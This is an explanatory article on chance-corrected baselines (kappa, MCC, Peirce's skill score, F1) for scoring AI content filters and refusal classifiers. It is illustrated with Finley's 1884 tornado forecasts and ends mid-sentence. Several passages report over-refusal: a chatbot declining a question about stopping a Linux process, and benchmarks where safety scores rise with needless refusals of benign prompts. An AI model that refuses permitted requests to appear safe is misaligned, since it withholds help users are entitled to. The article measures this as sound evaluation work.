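# Chance-corrected baselines for evaluating content filters and refusal classifiers

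## Why a filter's score needs a baseline

A content filter is a program that flags or passes a prompt, a response or a post. Companies that run AI chatbots use filters to check what goes into the chatbot, what comes out, or both. Many of these filters are language models trained to label text "safe" or "unsafe". Developers test a filter on already labelled items and publish its score. That score is hard to interpret by itself because a program that never looks at the text can sometimes score high too. A baseline is the score a comparison policy gets on the same test. Chance correction rescales the filter's score so that a policy with no knowledge of the content scores zero. People who work on this agree that some such correction is necessary but disagree about which policy should score zero.

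### Filters, refusals and the two-by-two table

In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, explains that a guardrail model (another name for a learned content filter) reads a piece of content and decides whether it is safe, but does not chat or carry out tasks. Under the policy the firm wrote for some of the models it tested, a filter should flag a request for instructions to build a pipe bomb but pass a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history.

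"Refusal classifier" has two meanings. It can mean the chatbot's own decision to refuse or comply, which in effect sorts requests into two groups and can be scored. *Mistral 7B* (2023), the report on an early open model from the French company Mistral, gives an example of a sorting error in which Meta's Llama 2 Chat 13B declined to answer "How to kill a linux process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. The term can also mean a refusal detector, a separate program that labels a model's response as a refusal or not. WildGuard, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, does this and also judges whether the request was harmful and whether the response was.

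Those judgments can differ for the same response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a filter for chatbot responses, labels a response unsafe if it begins by declining the request but then explains the procedure anyway. A refusal detector that gave too much weight to the first sentence would call the same response a refusal. *RealGuard* (2026) accordingly has separate scores for harmful requests, harmful responses and refusal detection, and a reader has to check which one a headline number refers to. The item to be detected is a refusal for the third score and a harmful request or response for the other two.

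Once the labels and the verdicts are in, every item falls into one of four cells:

| | Harmful item | Benign item |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it, or model refuses | hit | false alarm |
| Filter passes it, or model complies | miss | correct negative |

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of a student who is afraid of failing an exam and asks, "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A filter that reacts to the word "bomb" will raise a false alarm for this question.

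A handful of rates come straight from the table:

- The hit rate, H, is hits divided by all harmful items. Machine-learning papers usually call it recall.
- The false-alarm rate, F, is false alarms divided by all benign items. Its complement, 1 − F, is specificity.
- Prevalence, π, is the share of all items that are harmful.
- The flag rate, b, is the share of all items that the filter flags, so b = πH + (1 − π)F.
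- Precision is hits divided by everything flagged.
- Accuracy is hits plus correct negatives, divided by all items.

H describes the filter's behaviour on harmful items, and F describes it on harmless ones. Accuracy combines the two according to π, the proportion of test items that are harmful: accuracy = πH + (1 − π)(1 − F). When harmful items are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the second term. A filter that flags nothing has H = 0 and F = 0, so its accuracy is 1 − π, or 99% if one item in a hundred is harmful. Flagging nothing, flagging everything and flagging at random at a fixed rate are all trivial policies that ignore the content.

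### The tornado forecasts of 1884

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in the 1880s, as Murphy (1996) describes in *The Finley Affair*. Between March and May 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. For each district, he classed conditions over the next several hours as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Over the three months, his 2,803 forecasts produced 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives. Finley published the percentage that were correct, which comes to 96.6% overall.

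Tornadoes had occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions. Somebody who never forecast a tornado would have been right on the other 2,752, or 98.2%, while missing every tornado. Within weeks, a correspondent signing as "G." made this point in a letter in *Science* (15 August 1884), writing that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could score 95% by predicting no tornadoes for a whole season (quoted in Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*).

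Finley's forecasts did show skill, though. His hit rate was 28/51, or 55%, against a false-alarm rate of 72/2,752, or 2.6%. If 100 tornado forecasts were scattered at random over the same occasions, the expected number of hits would be 100 × 51/2,803, which is fewer than two. Ebert and Milne observe that Finley's 28 hits were about fifteen times as many. Accuracy therefore ranked a forecaster with skill below one with none, and those who replied to Finley were trying to find a score that would rank them correctly.

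In September 1884, G. K. Gilbert proposed correcting Finley's score for the 1.8 hits expected by chance. He subtracted them from both Finley's 28 hits and the 123 occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, then divided the first result by the second to get a "ratio of success" of 0.216. In November, the logician and philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some fraction of the predictions and a random one the rest, and asked what fraction would reproduce Finley's table. That fraction is 0.523, which equals Finley's hit rate minus his false-alarm rate. In December, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle offered a third measure, on which Finley scored 0.142.

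Doolittle returned to the question in 1888 and removed the chance successes from both kinds of forecast, tornado and no tornado. The result was 0.355, from a formula statisticians now call kappa. He did not recommend the formula, because he thought percentages that average two such different kinds of prediction were worthless, and that removing chance successes "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

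Two later contributors doubted that chance was the right comparison. H. H. Clayton, working with forecasts from the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, argued in 1889 that a forecast has value only if it beats what anyone could predict from well-known facts about the local climate. He also objected that Gilbert had taken the event's frequency from the period being tested instead of from earlier records. Nichols wrote in 1890 that the proper test of a weather service was its value to the community. He wanted to compare what people gained or lost by acting on the forecasts with what they would have gained or lost by relying on ordinary weather lore.

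Meteorologists still teach the case. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, works through the same table using the scores' modern names and adds that Finley forecast tornadoes roughly twice as often as they occurred.

### The same fault today

Developers of content filters mostly know that accuracy is unsafe when harm is rare. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a report on a Chinese-language filter, gives the usual reason for preferring F1: accuracy can mislead on imbalanced safety data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and in terms of the table it is

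F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Correct negatives do not appear in it, so a filter that flags nothing earns zero, however rare harm is. That deals with the ignoramus of 1884. It does nothing about his opposite number, the filter that flags everything. Such a filter has a hit rate of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, and putting those into the harmonic mean gives

F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

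A filter that flags every item gets an F1 of 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign items, but only 0.02 when 1% of the items are harmful. This baseline depends entirely on the share of harmful items in the test, and many safety tests are close to balanced. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, showed that a classifier with no information maximizes F1 by labelling every item positive. They considered this undesirable because positives are usually scarce.

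*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in R-Judge, a benchmark that people use. The model being tested reads 571 stored records of AI agents at work and judges whether each one is unsafe. Since 52.7% of the records are labeled unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell unsafe records from benign ones to some degree.

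The ordering of models near that floor is just as odd. OpenAI's o3-mini recognized 97% of the benign records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B recognized only 4% of them, yet its F1, calculated from the rates Wang and colleagues report, is also about 0.70. F1 therefore doesn't distinguish a model that used the label "unsafe" sparingly from one that used it almost every time.

Accuracy needs a baseline in grounded question answering, where a model has to answer from a set of retrieved documents and should refuse when they don't contain enough information. Here the model itself decides whether to refuse, and the items to catch are unanswerable questions instead of harmful ones, but the baseline is calculated the same way. *From Evidence to Judgment*, by Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, introduces a benchmark of 736 questions, of which 608 are answerable, so a model that never refuses makes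 the right decision on 82.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B, given a short prompt, made the right decision on 82.5% while refusing almost none of the questions it should have refused. Before fine-tuning, none of the models tested beat 82.6% by more than the margin of noise; after fine-tuning, all of them scored between 92.7% and 97.6%.

Mishra and colleagues also give an F1 for refusals, which exposes models that never refuse. Its baseline is about 0.30, the score of a model that refuses every question, and five of the eight results they tabulate for untuned models are lower.

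In the extreme case, a test contains only harmful items. Prevalence is then 1, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score because there are no benign items on which to raise a false alarm. *Mistral 7B* reports that, with a recommended system prompt, the model declined 100% of a set of harmful questions. It also reports a general ability score, which a model that refused everything could not have matched. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) studies prompts that attackers disguise by encoding them, and finds that Llama-3.1-8B refuses 99% of the harmful ones. That rate is equally consistent with recognizing the harm and with refusing anything encoded, and only benign prompts in the same encoding can show which explanation is right. The refusal rate on those benign prompts must also be compared with the rate on the same prompts in plain text. If the model refuses 99% of the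 encoded versions, the encoding has greatly increased refusals if the plain-text rate is 10%, but has barely changed them if it is 95%.

The problem also occurs in real models. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared safety scores with results on benign questions close to the boundary. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% for safety but complied with only 78–84% of the benign questions. Across all the models compared, safety scores rose with the rate of needless refusal (rank correlation 0.84). Much of what a harmful-only test measures is general readiness to refuse.

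### What developers publish

F1 is the standard headline for learned filters, usually averaged over several benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues put theirs at 83.6 out of 100, averaged over six English tests of chatbot responses, and they add precision, recall and both error rates. They also publish the share of unsafe items in each test, which is enough to work out what flagging everything would earn:

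| Benchmark | Unsafe items | Flag everything | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | HaloGuard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 50.0% | 66.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 | 96.4 |
| SafeRLHF | 55.2% | 71.1 | 45.2 | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| BeaverTails | 57.4% | 72.9 | 67.9 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 48.5% | 65.3 | 66.1 | 86.1 | 83.5 |
| XSTest-Response | 17.5% | 29.8 | 89.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 16.7% | 28.6 | 69.5 | 78.9 | 71.9 |
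| Average | | 55.7 | 70.5 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

SafeRLHF is a set of question-and-answer pairs with human safety labels. A program that flagged every response without reading it would score 71.1 on this set, while the best rival filter scored 70.5. Lenin and colleagues took the rivals' scores from other developers' reports, so the comparison may not hold if those developers used a different mix of items.

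The rivals still have some use on that set. *RealGuard* reports a recall of 54% and an accuracy of 76% for Llama Guard 3 over a similar group of response tests, which fits a filter that flags sparingly and is often right. F1 penalizes that habit heavily when half the test items are harmful. The last row also matters because a worthless filter would score around 56 on these tests, so 83.6 is closer to worthless than it would seem to a reader who takes zero as the bottom of the scale.

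For its internal test, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses multi-policy accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the model's labels match the reference labels under every policy. The larger model got 46.3%. The score for always answering "no violation" depends on how many items break no policy, but the report gives neither that number nor a score for any trivial baseline. On ToxicChat, a public set of real user prompts, the larger model's F1 was 79.3. Artificial Analysis puts the toxic share of that set at roughly 7%, so flagging everything would earn an F1 of about 13, far below 79.3. On BeaverTails, an F1 of 79.3 would be only six points above the score for flagging everything.

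OpenAI also tested these models as chatbots, although it advises against using them that way. The score was the share of disallowed requests that did not lead to unsafe output, so a model that refused every request would have scored perfectly.

Artificial Analysis leads with an average F1 over three sets of prompts, then charts recall against specificity because F1 does not show where the errors come from. This is better than reporting F1 alone. Scores are harder to compare when a filter's setting is chosen separately for each benchmark. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode and a loose mode, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) averages the better mode's score on each benchmark. The setting of a deployed filter cannot be chosen this way. Lenin and colleagues used one decision rule throughout, and estimate that tuning thresholds for each benchmark would have inflated their average by about three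 points.

Papers also use the same name for different scores. Lenin and colleagues use "macro F1" for the average F1 across benchmarks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on a filter for prompt attacks, uses it for the average of the F1 for unsafe items and the F1 for safe items. On a balanced test, a filter that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 for unsafe items, but a macro F1 of 0.33 under the second definition.

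The usual measure of chatbots' own refusals is even cruder. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested leading models on biological research prompts, reports that academic and developer evaluations have mainly used the overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in that comparison, but its refusals barely distinguished prompts that should be refused from those that should not.

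### A common form for the correction

Most of the proposed corrections have the same shape, the skill score:

skill = (score − reference) / (perfect − reference).

A skill score divides the improvement over a reference policy by the largest improvement possible. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative score is worse. Barnes, Leka and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods, I*, used it to compare methods for predicting solar flares, which, like tornadoes, are rare. Only 0.7% of the observations in their data preceded a larger flare, so a forecaster who never predicted one would be right 99.3% of the time. For these larger flares, no method was substantially better than forecasting the long-run average rate.

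The "score" in the formula can be accuracy, F1 or anything else with a known maximum. The reference is harder to choose, and Finley's table shows how much the choice can change the result. He made 2,708 correct forecasts out of 2,803. If the reference is never forecasting a tornado, which gets 2,752 right, his skill is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. If the reference is issuing 100 tornado forecasts at random, which can be expected to get about 2,656 right, his skill is (2,708 − 2,656)/(2,803 − 2,656), which is Doolittle's 0.355. With the same forecasts and the same measure of success, Finley did worse than the first reference but came about a third of the way from the second to a perfect score.

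There are four main views about what the reference should be for a safety classifier:

- It should be a flagger that flags as often as the filter does but pays no attention to content, so that the score counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce at those rates; kappa works this way, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a close relative.
- It should be any random flagger at all, whatever its flag rate, which leads to Peirce's measure, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.
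- It should be the cheaper of flagging everything and flagging nothing, once somebody has stated how many false alarms one miss is worth.
- It should be a strong simple rival, such as a keyword list or the filter already in use, because beating a policy that reads nothing is too easy.

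## The case for subtracting expected agreement

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to measure how far two raters agree when they sort the same subjects into categories. Earlier researchers had mostly reported the share of subjects on which the raters agreed. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, 1999) points out that some of that agreement would occur even if the raters had no tendency to classify the same subjects alike.

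Suppose two raters each approve 80% of cases, independently of each other. They will both approve 64% of the cases and both reject 4%, so they will agree on 68%. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text, includes an example in which two observers also agree on 68% of subjects. That is no more than independent observers would reach, even though it looks only a little worse than another pair's 80%.

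The effect is larger when one category is rare. Artstein, a computational linguist, describes a text of about 19,000 words in which about 200 belong to passages that rename a gene. If two annotators each marked 200 words and had none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

People who favor subtracting expected agreement conclude that only agreement above the expected level shows that two raters are responding to the same thing in the material. To score a filter, they treat its flags as one rater's judgments and the labels as the other's.

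### Kappa and the Heidke skill score

Take a filter with flag rate b and a test with prevalence π. If flags and labels were independent, a share πb of all items would be both harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)(1 − b) would be both benign and passed. The expected agreement is the sum of the two:

expected agreement = πb + (1 − π)(1 − b).

The observed agreement is the filter's accuracy. Putting both into the general skill formula, with 1 as the perfect score, gives kappa:

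κ = (accuracy − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A filter that flags nothing has b = 0, so its expected agreement is 1 − π. Its accuracy is also 1 − π, so kappa is zero. For a filter that flags everything, expected agreement and accuracy both equal π, and kappa is again zero. A filter that flags at random has a kappa of zero on average, although on a small test it may be slightly above or below zero by chance.

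Weather forecasters use the same formula as the Heidke skill score. EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)*, a teaching page for meteorologists, takes the proportion correct as the score and the proportion correct by chance as the reference. It builds the chance term from the totals of the two-by-two table:

(flagged × harmful + passed × benign) / n²,

where n is the number of items. Dividing each total by n turns the four of them into b, π, 1 − b and 1 − π, so the chance term is the expected agreement and the two scores are identical. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification*, treat the names as synonyms.

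Applied to Finley's tornado forecasts, the formula gives Doolittle's figure of 1888. With π at 51/2,803, or 0.0182, and b at 100/2,803, or 0.0357, the steps are:

- agreement expected on tornadoes: 0.0182 × 0.0357 = 0.0006
- agreement expected on their absence: 0.9818 × 0.9643 = 0.9468
- total expected agreement: 0.9474
- observed agreement: 2,708/2,803 = 0.9661
- κ = (0.9661 − 0.9474) / (1 − 0.9474) = 0.36

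Nearly all the expected agreement came from occasions when no tornado occurred and Finley forecast none. Expected agreement was about 95%, which left only about five percentage points in which he could show skill.

According to EUMeTrain, forecasters like the score because it is easy to compute and because chance is "relatively easy to beat". A tougher reference, such as forecasting that today's weather will continue, needs its own contingency table, whereas forecasters can calculate expected agreement from the table they already have.

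Kappa can distinguish some filters that have similar F1 scores. On R-Judge, o3-mini and Llama-3.1-8B had nearly the same F1 score, but the published rates imply a kappa of about 0.5 for o3-mini and less than 0.05 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Other definitions of chance

Cohen assumed that each rater has their own rate of saying yes. Scott's pi, a slightly older coefficient, assumes that both raters share one rate. Its expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the average of the two observed rates. This equals Cohen's figure when the raters' rates match. When they differ, it is higher, so pi is lower than Cohen's kappa. With two raters, two categories and no missing labels, Krippendorff's alpha is Scott's pi with a small-sample correction. Alpha also handles more than two raters, missing labels and categories where some disagreements are larger than others.

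Gwet's AC1 instead assumes that raters always classify easy cases correctly and guess at random on hard ones, so that only agreement on the hard cases is due to chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls this "occasional guessing". It accepts the model but argues that Gwet's formula is a biased estimate of the chance agreement the model implies. With two categories, the formula sets expected agreement at 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half and shrinks towards zero as a category becomes rare, whereas kappa's expected agreement rises towards one.

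The four coefficients can be worked out for Finley and for somebody who never forecasts a tornado:

| Coefficient | Expected agreement, Finley | Score, Finley | Score, never forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.947 | 0.355 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | 0.948 | 0.353 | −0.009 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.948 | 0.354 | −0.009 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.052 | 0.964 | 0.981 |

AC1 gives a higher score to someone who never forecasts a tornado than to Finley, the same fault that Finley's critics found in accuracy. It may be useful for comparing human raters, but it gives credit to a filter that flags nothing when harm is rare.

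Gwet was responding to a real complaint about kappa, though. Raters can agree on almost every patient and still get a low kappa if the illness is rare, a result that *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes as highly contradictory. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* gives an example in which two raters assessed 19 people for antisocial personality disorder and agreed on 17 of them, or 89%. Kappa was 0.44 and AC1 was 0.87. Sixteen people were diagnosed by neither rater, one by both, and two by only one. Only the last three provide evidence of whether the raters can recognize the disorder, and kappa's standard error of 0.33 reflects that small number.

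The verbal labels researchers attach to these numbers add to the problem. Landis and Koch proposed a scale on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". On this scale, Finley's agreement with the weather would be fair by kappa and almost perfect by AC1. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary.

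### MCC as a correlation

The Matthews correlation coefficient starts from the same comparison with independence but divides by something else. Write 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one, and likewise 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. The average label is then π and the average flag is b. Multiplying an item's label by its flag gives 1 only for a hit, so the covariance of labels and flags is the share of items that are hits minus the share expected under independence:

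covariance = πH − πb.

A variable that is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(π(1 − π)). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation:

MCC = (πH − πb) / √(π(1 − π) × b(1 − b)).

In counts, this becomes

MCC = (hits × correct negatives − false alarms × misses) / √(flagged × passed × harmful × benign).

For Finley the numerator is 73,384 and the denominator about 194,775, so MCC is 0.38.

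That is close to his kappa because the two measures are related. Accuracy minus expected agreement is exactly twice the covariance, so kappa and MCC always have the same sign. They are equal when the filter flags as often as harm occurs, and otherwise MCC is further from zero. Opitz's *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* finds kappa slightly easier to interpret because its denominator is the distance from chance to a perfect score. The paper also shows that an extra error can sometimes raise either coefficient. With two classes, this can happen only to a filter already doing worse than chance. For example, a filter that gets both items of a two-item test wrong has a kappa of −1, and one further false alarm raises it to −0.8.

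Chicco and Jurman (2020) argue in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that MCC is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix, in proportion to the numbers of positive and negative items. One of their invented examples resembles a safety test, with 50 positives and 50 negatives. The classifier catches 47 of the positives but also flags 45 of the negatives. Its F1 is 0.66, about the same as flagging everything would give, and its MCC is 0.07. In another example, with 91 positives and 9 negatives, the classifier flags everything except one positive. Its accuracy is 0.90, its F1 is 0.95, and its MCC is −0.03.

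They also trained five kinds of classifier to recognize colon cancer from gene activity in tissue samples from 62 people. A nearest-neighbour method ranked first on both F1 and accuracy, finding 92% of the patients but clearing only 52% of the healthy people. Gradient boosting, which found 85% and cleared 69%, ranked first on MCC. With so few samples, this is weak evidence about which method is better, but it shows that the choice of score can change which one ranks first.

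Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) state the claim about the four cells more exactly in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. A high MCC guarantees that a filter has a high hit rate, a low false-alarm rate, high precision, and a high share of benign items among those it passes. A high F1 guarantees only a high hit rate and high precision.

A low MCC means that at least one of the four rates is poor, but it doesn't identify which one or measure how close a filter is to chance. In one example from Chicco and colleagues, a classifier catches 100 of 101 positives and clears 95% of 99,900 negatives, yet its MCC is 0.14 because only about 2% of its flags are correct. They warn readers not to mistake this for guessing. These limits fit poorly with the stronger claim Chicco and Jurman (2023) later made in the title of *The Matthews correlation coefficient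 (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, that MCC should be the standard metric for judging any two-class classifier. Opitz declines to recommend a single metric for every purpose, which seems safer.

MCC is also undefined where a baseline matters most, when a filter flags everything or nothing. The standard deviation of its flags is then zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. Chicco and Jurman replace the empty cells with a tiny number ε. As ε shrinks, MCC approaches 0 roughly in proportion to √ε, so they assign such a filter a score of 0. Most users adopt 0 by convention. Kappa is defined in these cases as long as the test contains both items that should be flagged and items that should not.

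Neither score is useful on a test that contains only harmful items. Chicco and Jurman give an MCC of 1 to a classifier whose results all fall in one correct cell of the confusion matrix. By that rule, a model would score 1 if it refused every prompt in a harmful-only set, but 0 if it refused 99% of them.

### Two raters and no answer key

The case for subtracting expected agreement is strongest in the setting Cohen had in mind, where two people label the same items. Suppose a company audits its safety labels by having two reviewers read the same 1,000 posts, and each marks 20 as harmful. If they mark none of the same posts, they still agree on 96.0% of the 1,000. If they mark ten of the same posts, they agree on 98.0%. Those percentages are close, but kappa is −0.02 in the first case and 0.49 in the second.

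In an audit like this, neither reviewer's labels are the ground truth, so calculating a hit rate or a false-alarm rate requires first deciding whose labels to trust. Swapping the reviewers leaves kappa and MCC unchanged, but it generally changes Peirce's measure, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, when the two reviewers mark different numbers of posts as harmful. The random comparison also has a natural meaning for reviewers, since it describes two people who each have a usual rate of saying "harmful" but choose the particular posts independently.

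An audit still requires choosing among the coefficients. If two reviewers use the same guidelines and one flags twice as often as the other, the gap is a sign that the guidelines are unclear. Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha penalize that gap more than kappa does. Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighted coefficients of the alpha type, which count some disagreements as worse than others, may suit many labelling tasks better than kappa, although their values are even harder to interpret.

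### The objection from known truth

Scoring a filter against settled labels is a different task, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to using kappa for it. They discuss how to choose a judge, a model or person who labels chatbots' responses so that evaluators can compare how often each chatbot misbehaves. Kappa measures how consistently two annotators label the same items, but an evaluator choosing a judge wants to know how often the judge is right. They write that "Correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known." They also criticize how kappa behaves when one class is rare.

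The reply is that knowing the correct label for every item doesn't establish what score a content-blind filter would earn. Finley's 96.6% accuracy in 1884 was misleading even though nobody disputed where the tornadoes had struck. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) provides a current example from outside safety. Professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, and colleagues checked which ones contained a grammatical error. The test has 50 faulty and 50 correct sentences per language, so a model that always gives the same answer is right half the time. An accuracy of 50% is therefore no evidence of skill, even though the labels are as settled as such labels can be. Burkert and colleagues report MCC as their main score for this task, set it to 0 for constant answers, and find that the best of more than 50 models reaches only 0.36.

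Collot and colleagues, in effect, also use a baseline. The score they recommend, balanced accuracy, is Peirce's measure on a different scale, and it gives every random guesser an expected score of one half. They are better read as objecting to kappa's particular baseline, which depends on the filter being scored.

That dependence has odd consequences. Take 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and two filters that each make 120 mistakes:

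| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious filter | 40 | 60 | 60 | 88% | 82% | 0.33 |
| Eager filter | 90 | 10 | 110 | 88% | 74% | 0.54 |

The eager filter gets the higher kappa because flagging 200 prompts at random would produce more mistakes than flagging 100 at random. Someone who wants evidence that a filter can recognize harm may accept that reasoning, since 88% agreement is harder to reach by luck when a filter flags so often. An operator who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad has no reason to prefer either filter, because both make 120 mistakes.

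## The case for comparing hits with false alarms

Kappa compares each filter with a random flagger that flags exactly as often, so two filters with different flag rates have different opponents. The measure C. S. Peirce proposed in 1884 removes the need to match flag rates. It is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

J = H − F.

A J of 1 means the filter flags every harmful item and no benign ones. A J of 0 means it flags both kinds at the same rate, and a negative J means it flags benign items at a higher rate than harmful ones.

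Researchers in several fields have reinvented this measure. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, traces its history in meteorology and uses Peirce's name for it, since Peirce was first. Ebert and Milne and Collot and colleagues list more of the names:

- in meteorology, the Peirce skill score, the Hanssen–Kuipers discriminant, Kuipers' performance index or the true skill statistic
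- in medicine, Youden's J or the Youden index, usually written as sensitivity + specificity − 1
- in machine learning, informedness, bookmaker informedness, ΔP or net detection rate
- in information retrieval, recall minus fallout.

Balanced accuracy carries the same information on another scale. It is the average of the hit rate and the specificity, so

balanced accuracy = (H + 1 − F)/2 = (J + 1)/2.

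Balanced accuracy and Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, always rank filters in the same order. Collot and colleagues recommend publishing balanced accuracy because people are used to scores between 0 and 1 and it extends easily to more than two categories. But a filter that does no better than chance scores 0.5, which readers may mistake for partial success.

### Why every trivial policy scores zero

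Suppose a policy flags each item with probability r, regardless of its content. On average, it flags a share r of the harmful items and the same share of the benign ones, so H = F = r and J = H − F = 0. This holds however common harm is and for any r, including r = 1 (flagging everything) and r = 0 (flagging nothing).

For those two extremes J is exactly zero on any test that contains both kinds of item. For values of r in between, zero is the average result, and a single test may come out a little above or below it. Stephenson gives the standard error of J as

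√( H(1 − H)/harmful items + F(1 − F)/benign items ).

On a test with 100 harmful and 100 benign items, the standard error of J is 0.07 for a policy that flags half of all items at random. A J of 0.1 on a test that size is therefore weak evidence that a filter can tell harmful items from benign ones. Finley's tornado forecasts had a J of 0.523, also with a standard error of about 0.07, so luck is not a plausible explanation for their score.

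Peirce's mixture of an infallible forecaster and a random one leads to the same formula. If the infallible forecaster makes a share i of the forecasts and the random one predicts the event with probability r, then the hit rate is H = i + (1 − i)r and the false alarm rate is F = (1 − i)r. Subtracting F from H leaves i, the infallible forecaster's share.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) plot shows this result, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. A filter that flags nothing is at the bottom-left corner, one that flags everything is at the top-right corner, and filters that flag at random lie on the diagonal between them. Each filter is one point, and J is its height above the diagonal. If a filter gives each item a numerical score, changing the threshold for flagging traces out a curve, and J is largest where the curve is furthest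 above the diagonal.

It also follows that adding or withdrawing flags at random cannot improve a positive J. Stephenson imagines Finley withdrawing 49% of his tornado forecasts at random, to match how often tornadoes occurred. His accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%, but his J would have halved to 0.261, because random withdrawal shrinks H and F in the same proportion. Adding flags at random also shrinks J, because it moves the filter's point in a straight line towards the top-right corner.

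J, kappa and MCC are all based on the covariance of labels and flags, which equals π(1 − π)(H − F). J divides this covariance by π(1 − π), which depends only on the test set. The divisors in kappa and MCC also depend on how often the filter flags.

### Ebert and Milne's three constraints

Ebert and Milne, two philosophers, argue that J is the only adequate skill score in the literature for yes-or-no forecasts of rare and severe events. They require a score to correct for chance, have the right "direction of fit", and count misses more heavily than false alarms.

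Accuracy and F1 both fail the first condition, for the reasons already given.

Direction of fit is an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Ebert and Milne argue that a forecaster is like the detective, because forecasts have to match the weather, not the other way around. A score should therefore hold the number of actual events fixed and measure how many of them the forecaster predicted.

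Precision is the share of "yes" forecasts that came true, so it conditions on the forecast rather than on what happened, which in their view is the wrong direction. The Clayton skill score has the same fault, since it is precision minus the share of "no" forecasts that turned out wrong. Finley scores 0.272 on it. Doolittle's first measure, on which Finley scored 0.142, is J multiplied by the Clayton score, so it mixes the two directions. F1 also mixes them, because it combines precision with recall.

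Their complaint about kappa is subtler, and Finley's numbers make it easier to follow. He got about 52.4 more forecasts right than someone who issued 100 tornado forecasts at random. J divides this margin by a perfect forecaster's margin over someone issuing the same number of tornado forecasts at random. A perfect forecaster would have issued only 51, and someone issuing 51 at random would get about 2,702.9 of the 2,803 forecasts right. The perfect forecaster's margin is therefore 100.1, and J is 52.4/100.1, or 0.523.

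Kappa divides the same 52.4 by 147.4, the gap between a perfect record and 100 random tornado forecasts. Ebert and Milne call this comparison incoherent because a perfect forecaster would not have issued 100 tornado forecasts. They do not object to kappa as a measure of how far a forecaster reduced the errors expected by chance, which is how many of its users read it.

The condition on misses is specific to severe events. J can be written as

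J = 1 − misses/harmful items − false alarms/benign items,

so when harm is rare, each miss costs more than each false alarm. Ebert and Milne illustrate this with two forecasters who each have 5 hits, 500 correct negatives and 6 errors. Forecaster A has 1 miss and 5 false alarms and gets a J of 0.823. Forecaster B has 5 misses and 1 false alarm and gets 0.498. Kappa is 0.619 for both.

The example is not quite fair to kappa. A faced 6 events and B faced 10, so the two were not forecasting the same weather, although direction of fit is supposed to hold the weather fixed. If both face the same 511 occasions, 10 of them events, and make the same errors as before, the scores are:

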